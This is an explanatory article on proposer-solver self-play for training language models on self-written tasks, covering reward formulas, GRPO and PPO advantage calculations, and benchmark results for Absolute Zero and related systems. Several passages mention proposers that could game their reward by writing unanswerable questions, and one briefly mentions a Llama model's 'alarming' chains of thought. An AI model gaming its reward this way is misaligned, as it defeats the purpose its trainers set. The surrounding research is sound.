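# Proposer–solver self-play: training one language model on tasks it sets for itself

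## How one model can set tasks for itself

Proposer–solver self-play trains a large language model on problems it writes for itself. As the *proposer*, the model writes a task, and as the *solver*, it makes several attempts at that task. A checker, often a computer program, grades the attempts. The solver earns reward for right answers, and the proposer earns reward that depends on the solver's results. Versions for reasoning models multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and their terminology varies. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), for example, gives "challenger" and "questioner" as other names for the proposer.

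### One round of training

Suppose a prompt asks the model for a short Python program and an input to run it on. The model writes this, with the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]:

```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        total += x if i % 2 == 0 else -x
    return total * len(xs)
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 50. The model did not need to know that number to write the task. The training code then gives the same model a new prompt containing the program and the input, but not the result, and has it predict what the program returns. It collects eight answers, two of which are 50. The other six are wrong, and some of them are 10, the result of leaving out the final multiplication.

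The *solve rate*, s, is the fraction of attempts that succeed, here 2/8 or 0.25. The solver earns 1 for each right answer and, in the simplest scoring, 0 for each wrong one. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, or 0 if no attempt succeeds. This task therefore earns 0.75, but it would have earned 0 if all eight attempts had succeeded or all had failed. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses eight attempts per proposed task, as in this example, to estimate the solve rate.

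Some proposals never reach the solver. For instance, a program that crashes has no output to predict. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which formalizes this kind of round, places a *data gate* after the interpreter. This function returns 1 or 0 for each task, which determines whether the task may enter the training pool.

### From scores to changed weights

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It treats the model as a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a *prompt* x, the text the model receives. A *sampled attempt* (or rollout) is one response drawn at random according to those probabilities, so eight attempts at one question can differ. The *reward* is the number a response receives. When the proposer and solver have *shared weights*, they are the same policy and differ only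 in their prompts.

A *policy gradient* is the calculation that says how to shift each weight so that well-rewarded responses become more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. In its basic form the change in the weights θ is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the sampled responses. The gradient term is the direction in which response yᵢ becomes more likely, and Aᵢ, the *advantage*, sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, usually an average of comparable rewards. The baseline makes the updates less noisy, because a response then counts only for how much better or worse it did than usual.

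In the example, the eight solver attempts average 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many systems also divide these advantages by the standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses this calculation. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains its solver with GRPO, as do several later groups.

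If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. Under GRPO, the solver learns nothing from such a question, which is largely why so many proposer rewards favour questions that the solver gets right on only some attempts. Zhao and colleagues instead take the average over all responses of the same role and task type, so a question that the solver always gets right can still change the weights a little.

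The proposer needs a baseline too, which has to come from other tasks. If the other tasks in the batch earned 0.5 on average, the program above has an advantage of +0.25, and the update makes the model slightly more likely to write similar programs. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) point out that applying GRPO to a proposer takes many responses. Writing m candidate tasks from one prompt and attempting each n times takes m(n + 1) responses, or 20 when m and n are both 4. They reduce this to six by writing one task per prompt, having the solver attempt it five times, and comparing its reward with those of similarly structured tasks from other prompts.

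### Why anyone would want a model to write its own tasks

Without the proposer, the round above is ordinary *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *LongZero* (2026) describes as the standard recipe for training reasoning. RLVR starts from a dataset of questions x with known answers y\*. The model generates its own reasoning and an answer y, a *verifier* compares y with y\*, and training maximises the expected reward over the dataset. Because only the final answer is checked, nobody has to write out the reasoning, but people still have to write or select the questions.

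Several groups see that as the limit of the method, for somewhat different reasons. Huang and colleagues stress the cost and labour. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that techniques that don't need known answers only shift the bottleneck to supplying good questions. Zhao and colleagues add that a system more capable than people might learn little from human-written tasks. They present this as a hypothetical future concern, and it carries less weight than the practical ones.

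*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, makes a more concrete argument. A set of questions fixed in advance, even a machine-written one, cannot adjust its difficulty as the model improves. Once the model always answers a question correctly that it used to get right in two of eight attempts, the question's advantages under GRPO are all zero and it stops contributing to training. Rewarding a proposer based on the current solver's results encourages it to move on to harder questions.

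Self-play removes the curated list of tasks, but it still relies on human input, because the starting model has learned from human text and someone has chosen the environment. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) make this point against systems that start from "zero" data in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They argue that a person who interacted only with a Python interpreter could learn every intricacy of Python, but not the knowledge that real codebases contain and that nobody can infer from the language. Their own proposer plants bugs in real software repositories instead. Their objection seems right about new facts, but it is weaker against the claim that practice helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

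### Older versions of the idea

Agents that invent their own problems are much older than language models. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) cites a 1991 technical report in which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to implement "curiosity and boredom" in neural controllers. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work in the 2000s, in which one agent invents questions and another tries to predict the answers.

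Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave the arrangement its usual name, asymmetric self-play, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2018). One agent acts in an environment, and a second agent then has to reach the same end state. As Chen and colleagues summarise the scheme, the first earns reward when the second fails. OpenAI later used it for robotic manipulation, and Sukhbaatar also co-wrote *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), which adapts it to language models. In the original design, the goal is certainly reachable because the first agent has just reached it. When a language model writes a question in words, there is no guarantee that the question can be answered.

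In their 2020 work on *unsupervised environment design*, Michael Dennis and colleagues guarded against impossible tasks in another way. Their proposer builds a whole environment, such as a maze, and two agents attempt it. The proposer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. This difference estimates the first agent's *regret*, which is how far it fell short of the best achievable score. If a maze has no way out, both agents fail and the proposer earns nothing.

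### Setting tasks is a different game from Go

Papers on the method often compare it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with only the rules of each game as input. The comparison explains the method's ambition better than its mechanics. In Go, both players have the same aim and, apart from turn order, the same moves. The rules determine who has won, and a player cannot win by making the game unwinnable for both sides.

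If the proposer is rewarded whenever the solver fails, its easiest strategy is to write questions that are wrong or have no answer, as Lu and colleagues observe of their own game. They therefore add a test that the proposer can pass only if the solver succeeds. The proposer takes an answer from a preset list, searches for material and writes a question. The solver first tries to answer it using the proposer's search results, and the question enters the contest only if the solver answers correctly. In the contest, the solver must do its own searching. Lu and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of competition and cooperation.

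*Absolute Zero* gives the proposer no reward for a task the solver never solves, on the grounds that such a task provides little or no learning signal, even though the interpreter guarantees that a correct output exists. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe *J-Zero* as adversarial but "not strictly zero-sum", because the proposer also loses reward for repetitive or malformed tasks. These rules all make the proposer's reward depend on something besides the solver's failure.

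Even with bad questions filtered out, proposer–solver self-play differs from self-play in Go because the solver trains on invented tasks to get better at other tasks, while a Go program trains on the game it will play. The scoring of a single round doesn't measure whether the solver has improved at those other tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that two tasks with the same solve rate s can exercise different skills, and a reward based only on s cannot distinguish them. This is the argument for using a *learning reward*, which is based on the solver's measured or estimated improvement, instead of a *difficulty reward*, which is based on the solve rate alone. *CompassPlay* estimates the improvement by comparing the weight change that a task's solution would cause with the change that reference solutions would cause.

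### How the systems differ

In some systems, the proposer and solver share weights. Others use *two copies* of the same starting model, one as proposer and one as solver, and train their weights separately. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) argues for sharing, saying that practice at writing valid optimisation problems helps a model solve them, and vice versa. But Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that the two tasks interfere with each other inside one model. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, keeps the weights separate but notes that they could be shared.

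Systems differ more in how they check the answer. The most reliable check is an interpreter or a proof checker. Without one, a system can take the solver's most common answer as correct (an *agreement reward*), ask a language model to judge, or trust an answer that the proposer supplies. Chen and colleagues reject trusting the proposer in their own system, because a proposer that comes from the same model as the solver is just as likely to be wrong. Yue and colleagues do trust the proposer's answer, but require the proposer to support it with retrieved passages. They acknowledge that this reduces wrong or ambiguous answers but does not eliminate them.

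In one well-known case, the proposer does not learn. Zhou and colleagues describe a single agent that plays both challenger and executor, but in their experiments the challenger is a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B. An automatic check keeps a task only if the task's own verification function accepts a sample solution and rejects three examples of failure. The challenger is not rewarded based on the executor's results, so it cannot learn to set harder tasks in response. In the table, "mixed results" means that some attempts at a task succeed and others fail.

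| System | Weights | What checks the answer | What pays the proposer | Does the proposer learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, Zhao and colleagues | Shared | Python interpreter | 1 − s for mixed results, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Self-Questioning Language Models, Chen and colleagues | Shared | Majority vote; for code, unit tests that the proposer writes | A flat 1 for mixed results; for code, when an answer passes some of the tests | Yes |
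| Self-Challenging Agents, Zhou and colleagues | One starting model; the challenger's copy stays fixed | Verification code that the challenger writes | Nothing | No |
| R-Zero, Huang and colleagues | Two copies | Majority vote | Most at s = ½, less a penalty for repetition | Yes, in alternation with the solver |
| Search Self-play, Lu and colleagues | Shared | Language-model judge, against a preset answer | 1 − s, for questions that pass the filters | Yes |
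| Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues | Shared | Tests from the repository, run by a script that the proposer writes | More for a lower s among mixed results; penalties for other outcomes and for invalid bugs | Yes |
| Dr. Zero, Yue and colleagues | Two copies | Match with the proposer's own answer | Most when exactly one attempt succeeds, plus a reward for format | Yes, in alternation with the solver |
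| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | Two copies, and a separate judge model | The judge's score | 1 − the mean score, less a penalty for repetition | Yes, and so does the judge |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Shared | Python interpreter | Estimated benefit to the solver on 32 reference problems in mathematics | Yes |
| *CompassPlay*, theorem proving | Two copies | Lean 4 proof checker | Similarity in training effect to the proof of a seed theorem, weighted by novelty | Yes |

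## The Absolute Zero Reasoner, step by step

Zhao and colleagues presented the Absolute Zero Reasoner in May 2025, and other groups have since rerun the method. The model trains only on short Python programs that it writes itself, and a Python interpreter checks every answer. Benchmarks then measure whether this practice helps with programming and mathematics problems that people wrote.

### The seed program and the task buffers

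Each task comes from a *triplet* (p, i, o): a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The first triplet contains the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This triplet is the only example Zhao and colleagues supply, and they note that the model could start without it.

Before training begins, the starting model writes programs with inputs, and the interpreter runs them to get the outputs. Each prompt includes up to six of the triplets (program, input and output) collected so far. With a batch size of 64, this stage ends at 256 triplets. They fill two *buffers*, or stores of past tasks, one for tasks where the model must find the output and one for tasks where it must find the input. The model then writes 256 more tasks, in which it must find the program, for a third buffer.

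During training, the proposer's prompt contains six triplets picked at random from a buffer and an instruction to write something different. Every valid proposal enters the buffer, even if it earns the proposer no reward. When a batch has fewer than 64 valid new tasks, the training code adds old ones to reach 64.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the six examples with a fixed prompt, the average maths score of a trained Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38.4% to 33.1%, and its coding score from 55.2% to 54.4%. They also tried favouring recent programs when choosing examples, but saw signs of collapse and went back to choosing uniformly.

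The starting material seems to matter less. Filling the first buffers with programming exercises from LeetCode raised early coding scores, but they levelled off at about the same point as in the standard setup. Maths scores were lower than in the standard setup.

### Three kinds of task

The earlier example program, which multiplies an alternating sum by the list's length, turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] into 50. Hiding a different part of this (program, input, output) triplet gives a different task.

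| Task type | What the proposer writes | What the solver sees | What the solver must supply | When the answer counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output | It equals the interpreter's output |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | An input | The program returns the same output for it |
| Induction | Several inputs and a message, for a program already in a buffer | The message and half of the input–output pairs | A program | It gives the right output for every pair |

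An abduction task can have many right answers. Here, for example, the one-item list [50] also produces 50. The checker therefore runs the program on the input the solver supplies and compares the outputs.

In an induction task, the proposer takes an existing program and writes a set of inputs for it, ten in one published example. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the proposer also writes a short message to narrow the choice. The solver's program must also work on input-output pairs that the solver hasn't seen. Otherwise, the solver could pass with a list of if-statements that covers only the examples it was shown.

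On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out induction lowered the maths average from 38.4% to 33.3%, and training on deduction alone lowered it to 32.0%. The coding average changed little, from 55.2% to 54.2% without induction and 54.6% with deduction alone. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the combined average by only 1.4 points. The published table gives one score per setup and no measure of spread, so the small differences in coding could easily be noise.

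### The validity checks

A proposed program has to pass three checks before the solver sees it:

1. The interpreter runs the program on the proposed input. It must finish without an error and return something.
2. The program must not use certain Python modules, including `random`, `datetime`, `subprocess` and several that give access to the operating system.
3. The interpreter runs the program again on the same input, and the two outputs must match.

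The third check matters because the solver's answer has to match a stored result. If a program's output varied between runs, a correct prediction could count as wrong. Formally, Zhao and colleagues require a program to give the same output on every run for every possible input, but they test this with two runs on one input. A program that returned 0 or 1 at random would pass half the time, so the ban on `random` probably excludes many of the programs this test would miss.

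These checks make sure that a task has a correct answer, but a valid program can still give that answer away. Some programs had comments explaining the code, and some had global variables that leaked the solution. Zhao and colleagues tried removing each, but performance fell both times, so they left them in. They argue that comments help because they are the proposer's only way to give the solver a hint, and a hint can make an otherwise impossible task solvable. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

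### One task from proposal to reward

Suppose the proposer, asked for an abduction task, writes the alternating-sum program with the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The interpreter returns 50 on both runs and finds no forbidden modules, so the triplet enters the abduction buffer.

The solver now sees the program and the number 50, and has to find an input. The training code samples eight attempts. Two give [50] and one gives [25, 0], which also works because 25 × 2 = 50. The other five fail, including [60, 10], which would be right without the final multiplication but produces 100. The solve rate is 3/8, or 0.375, so the proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

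These eight attempts are for estimating difficulty. The published settings list one response per prompt for the training batch, so the solver answers the task once more. Suppose it answers [50] and earns a reward of 1.

Both roles also face penalties for bad answers and bad formatting. The full rule for a response is:

- the role's own reward, if the response is acceptable;
- −0.5, if the response is wrong but correctly formatted;
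- −1, if the response has a formatting error.

The solver and the proposer must both put their reasoning and their answer between separate markers. A proposal counts as correctly formatted only if it also passes the validity checks, so a program that crashes earns −1. *CompassPlay*, which follows the same training setup, describes a fixed penalty for valid tasks that the solver always or never solves, instead of the published reward of 0. The code that people run may therefore differ from the published formula.

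### Six baselines and one update

The next step turns these rewards into advantages. There are three task types and two roles, which makes six groups of responses. Each has a batch of 64, so one update uses 384 responses. Zhao and colleagues call their method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, and it computes the advantage of a response with reward r as

A = (r − μₖ) / σₖ

where k is the response's group, μₖ is the average reward in that group, and σₖ is the standard deviation.

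Suppose the 64 abduction proposals in the example have an average reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The alternating-sum task then has an advantage of (0.625 − 0.125) / 0.5 = +1. Suppose also that half of the 64 abduction answers are right and the rest are wrong but correctly formatted. Their average reward is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the answer [50] has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.75 = +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

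If every answer in a group is correctly formatted, the advantages are the same whether a wrong answer earns −0.5 or 0, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The choice of −0.5 matters only when some responses in the group earn −1 for formatting errors, because it then determines how much worse a formatting error is than a wrong answer.

The separate averages keep one role's rewards from distorting the other's. Suppose the solver gets 90% of its answers right, for an average reward of 0.85, while the proposer's average is 0.125. A single average over both groups would be about 0.49. Training would then discourage a proposal that earned 0.4, because it would count as below average, even though it scored well above the proposer's own average. The six averages are a compromise between GRPO's average for each question and the single batch-wide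 average of REINFORCE++, the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues adapt. They don't adjust for how hard a particular question is.

The update uses the objective of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each token in a response, PPO divides the token's new probability by the probability it had when the model produced the response, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. *Clipping* removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it has moved too far from 1. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, and all 384 responses change the same weights. There is no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The settings specify 500 updates in total.

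### The 2025 results

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. They averaged the scores within each set and then averaged the two results. They used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so every question gets one reproducible answer.

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model specialised for programming. Its combined average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding average rose by 5.0 points and its maths average by 15.2, although the model had trained on no maths problems. The table gives the gains for all six starting models. For Qwen2.5-14B, Zhao and colleagues publish only the individual benchmark scores, so its row comes from averaging them in the same way.

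| Starting model | Combined average before | Combined average after | Gain | Coding gain | Maths gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

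Some of the maths benchmarks are very small. The two AIME sets, from an American competition, have 30 questions each, so the coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 set means it got six answers right instead of two. But the model also improved on the larger sets, so its maths gain is clearly more than a few lucky answers. For example, its score on the 500 questions in MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

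Zhao and colleagues conclude from the coder models that larger models gain more. The general-purpose models support this only weakly, gaining 7.0 points at 7B and 8.0 at 14B. The 14B coder model also had more room to improve in maths, because it started with a lower average than the 7B coder model (20.2 against 23.9).

How self-play compares with training on human-written data depends on the starting model. The coder version scored 50.4, beating the 48.6 of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model in the comparison. But Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 57,000 science and maths examples, started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. From the same start, the Absolute Zero Reasoner reached 46.8. Self-play therefore scored lower in the like-for-like comparison, though coming within two points of training on a large curated dataset is impressive.

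The claim about transfer from code to maths has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues report that other models trained on code gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. But four of those six models started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, and the standard instruction-tuned version already scored 37.0 in maths. The two that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play gained 15.2 points, far more than either, so the transfer looks real, but the gap is smaller than the average suggests.

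### The objection about Qwen models

All but one of the starting models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Qwen2.5 models can improve at maths even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on human-written questions and changed only the reward rule. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, by 24.1 when they rewarded only answers that matched an incorrect label, and by 21.4 when they rewarded each answer at random with a 50% chance.

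The interpreter checks the answers, so the Absolute Zero Reasoner's rewards are not random. The objection is that an improvement in a Qwen model doesn't show that the checked answers caused it, because almost any reinforcement learning might have brought out abilities the model already had.

This applies more to some models than to others. Zhao and colleagues did not train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained so much from random rewards. They did train the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, for which Shao and colleagues found clear gains from every reward except the random one, including the reward for incorrect labels. Shao and colleagues did not test the coder versions, which gained the most from self-play.

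One of their findings does seem relevant to a method that trains entirely on code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes out Python while solving a maths problem, even though it cannot run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards. Practice on Python programs might encourage the same habit in other Qwen models and so raise their maths scores without teaching them any new maths.

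Researchers still disagree about why useless rewards work. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which can strengthen behaviours that the model already favours even when the rewards carry no information. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's PPO objective also uses clipping.

Another explanation is that the models had seen the test questions before. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the technical report for Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review lists the strength of the starting model as a third possible explanation and concludes that the question is open.

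*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence from outside the Qwen family. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with openly published training stages, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The results differed, which must be due to what each checkpoint had already learned. Any gain from self-play may likewise depend on the model's earlier training.

The AIME 2025 questions offer a partial check, because they appeared after the Qwen2.5 models were trained. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on these questions by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. After self-play, Qwen2.5-7B went from one right answer to four, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from none to six. Memorised questions cannot explain these gains, but the gains amount to only a few questions and could still come from better use of existing skills.

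### What the Llama result and the reruns add

Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from self-play, about 70% of the 4.5 points it gained from training on human-written maths problems. Shao and colleagues found that useless rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family, so the Llama result suggests that self-play provides a real training signal. The same model also produced the alarming chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment".

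The gain is small and uneven. Most of the improvement in coding comes from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 0.0% to 8.5%. The score on MBPP+, another coding benchmark, fell from 53.7% to 50.8%. The starting score of zero may mean that the original model didn't format its answers as expected. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several claims about reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat what the original model can do with good prompting, but the Llama comparison doesn't establish that the trained model does.

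*CompassPlay* reran the original method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with three random seeds. Average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on three coding benchmarks and from 40.5% to 47.7% on five maths benchmarks. Two of the coding benchmarks involve finding a program's missing input or output, as the training tasks do, so improvement there is less surprising than in maths.

The rerun confirms that the method works on this model, but the maths gains are smaller on the benchmarks that both papers use:

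| Benchmark | Before and after, Zhao and colleagues | Before and after, *CompassPlay* rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |

Training length may account for part of the gap. The rerun lasted 200 steps, with scores averaged over steps 150 to 200, while the original settings specify 500. Even so, the average of three seeds is probably a safer guide than the original headline figure to what someone repeating the experiment would get in 200 steps.

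In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) reran the code on the 3B and 7B coder models to test whether self-play lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The trained models did better when k was small. When k was large, the original models did as well or better, though their lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already find in many attempts. This would appear as a large improvement under greedy decoding, which allows a single attempt.

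Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that self-play cannot go beyond the starting model. If that model gives every correct answer to a question a probability of zero, the solver never produces one and so is never rewarded for one. This is true, but language models normally give any text at least a tiny probability. For answers that are very unlikely but not impossible, the argument limits how much their total probability can grow in one update. Growth of 1% per update would still multiply it by about 145 over 500 updates. The pass@k measurements are therefore better evidence of a limit than the theoretical argument.

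Both reruns used Qwen coder models, so neither resolves the objection about Qwen. A more direct test would be to run the same self-play loop on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with random rewards for the solver. If maths scores rose nearly as much as before, the interpreter's feedback could not be the main cause of the gain.

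## Proposer rewards computed from the solver's success rate

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's rule of 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, is one of several difficulty rewards, which depend only on that rate. Most of these rules give a task little or nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. They differ in which solve rate between those extremes gets the highest reward, so some push the proposer towards much harder tasks than others do.

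### What each formula rewards

For a task that the solver solves in some attempts but not in others, four of the published rewards are:

- Zhao and colleagues: 1 − s
- Chen and colleagues: 1
- Huang and colleagues: 1 − 2|s − ½|
- Wei and colleagues: 1 − (1 + α)s, with α = 0.8

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver, which has the same weights, has to answer without the document. The proposer's reward is exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02), where s is the solver's success rate. The term s(1 − s) is the variance of the solver's scores. Both the variance and the reward are highest when half the attempts succeed, where the variance is 0.25.

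The table gives the proposer's reward for different numbers of successes in eight attempts. It applies every formula to the fraction of attempts verified as correct, although Huang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues for maths tasks, instead measure how often the model's answers match its most common answer.

| Formula | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
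| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Under 1 − s, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in exactly one of its eight attempts. Each further success lowers the reward by an eighth of a point, but if all eight attempts fail, the reward is zero.

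Self-play SWE-RL, in which the proposer plants bugs in real software, uses a rule of the same shape. The solver earns +1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 2s − 1 at success rate s. As long as some attempts still succeed and some still fail, one more success in eight attempts raises the solver's average by 0.25 and lowers the proposer's reward by 0.225. Wei and colleagues describe the two incentives as opposing.

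R-Zero's formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right half the time. Below that rate, another success benefits both the proposer and the solver, so their incentives conflict only above it. The SPICE reward also peaks at one half but falls more gradually, so a task with two successes in eight still receives a reward of 0.82.

The flat reward is the same for every mixed result, so the proposer only needs the solver to be inconsistent. In maths, Chen and colleagues sample four answers, and the proposer earns a reward of 1 if the most common answer appears two or three times. In coding, the proposer earns the reward if a solution passes some but not all of the five unit tests it wrote for the problem. This measure differs slightly from a solve rate. If every solution passed four tests and failed the fifth, the solve rate would be zero, but the proposer would still earn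 the full reward.

### The number of attempts sets the target

Taken literally, a reward of 1 − s favours tasks that the solver almost never solves. But the training code can only estimate the underlying probability of success, p, from how many of n attempts succeed. If p is 0.01 and n is 8, every attempt fails about 92% of the time and the proposer gets no reward. Wei and colleagues note that, for their own reward, a small sample cannot distinguish a tiny success rate from zero, so the proposer does better to keep the success rate safely above zero.

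The best margin under the Absolute Zero rule has a simple formula. We derive it here from the published reward, and the derivation does not come from either paper.

1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, 1 − s equals 1 − p.
2. This average counts the case of no successes as a reward of 1, when the rule actually gives 0. That case has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. The case where every attempt succeeds needs no correction, because 1 − s is already 0.
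3. The slope of this curve with respect to p is −1 + n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting it to zero gives the best value, p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)).

With eight attempts, the proposer therefore earns most from tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.65. The target success rate is 37% with four attempts, 17% with sixteen and 6% with sixty-four. Increasing n to measure difficulty more accurately thus also shifts the proposer's target toward harder tasks, perhaps unintentionally. The flat reward and R-Zero's formula treat success and failure symmetrically, so their targets stay at 50% for any number of attempts.

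The target success rate lies between 0 and 1 because of the rule for tasks with no successes. Lu and colleagues' published formula for their search system, 1 − s, omits that rule, so a question that the solver never answers earns the maximum reward of 1. The expected reward is then 1 − p, which keeps rising as p falls to zero. Only their separate solvability test guards against impossible questions.

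Penalizing success rates of 0 and 1 raises the target instead. For eight attempts, the best p would rise from 0.26 to about 0.30 if the fixed penalty that *CompassPlay* reports in the Absolute Zero setup were 0.5.

### The SWE-RL reward is the same curve

The SWE-RL reward also has a penalty at the extremes, but its target doesn't move, because the rest of the formula changes to match. Multiply the Absolute Zero reward by 1 + α and subtract α. A mixed result then earns (1 + α)(1 − s) − α, which simplifies to 1 − (1 + α)s, and a uniform result earns −α. This is exactly the SWE-RL rule. Its expected value is

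(1 + α)[(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ] − α

and it peaks at the same p, whatever the value of α. Wei and colleagues use eight attempts, so their target is also 0.26. They plot the expected reward and put the maximum at "around 0.2". The difference hardly matters in practice, since on the Absolute Zero scale a task with p = 0.2 earns 0.63, against 0.65 at the peak.

α does change how much worse an invalid proposal scores than a valid task that nobody can solve. Both systems give an invalid proposal −1. That is a full point below an unsolvable task in Absolute Zero, but only 0.2 below an unsolvable bug in SWE-RL, which in turn scores almost 1.6 below the best possible bug. The SWE-RL proposer therefore has nearly as much reason to avoid unsolvable bugs as invalid ones. Wei and colleagues chose −α over −1 for unsolvable bugs so that the two would still receive different rewards in training.

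They also consider a general family of rewards, sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, whose target success rate is approximately a/(a + b) when there are many attempts. A designer could choose the difficulty directly by setting a and b. For example, a = 1 and b = 4 would give a target of about 0.2.

The next table gives the expected reward for tasks of different underlying difficulty, again with eight attempts and a checked solve rate.

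| Underlying success rate p | 1 − s, zero at the extremes | Flat 1 for mixed results | 1 − 2\|s − ½\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The Absolute Zero rule gives nearly the same average reward for a task that the solver gets right one time in ten as for one it gets right half the time. R-Zero's formula gives a much higher reward for the second. Even at p = 0.5, R-Zero's average reward is only 0.73, because eight attempts split exactly four and four only 27% of the time.

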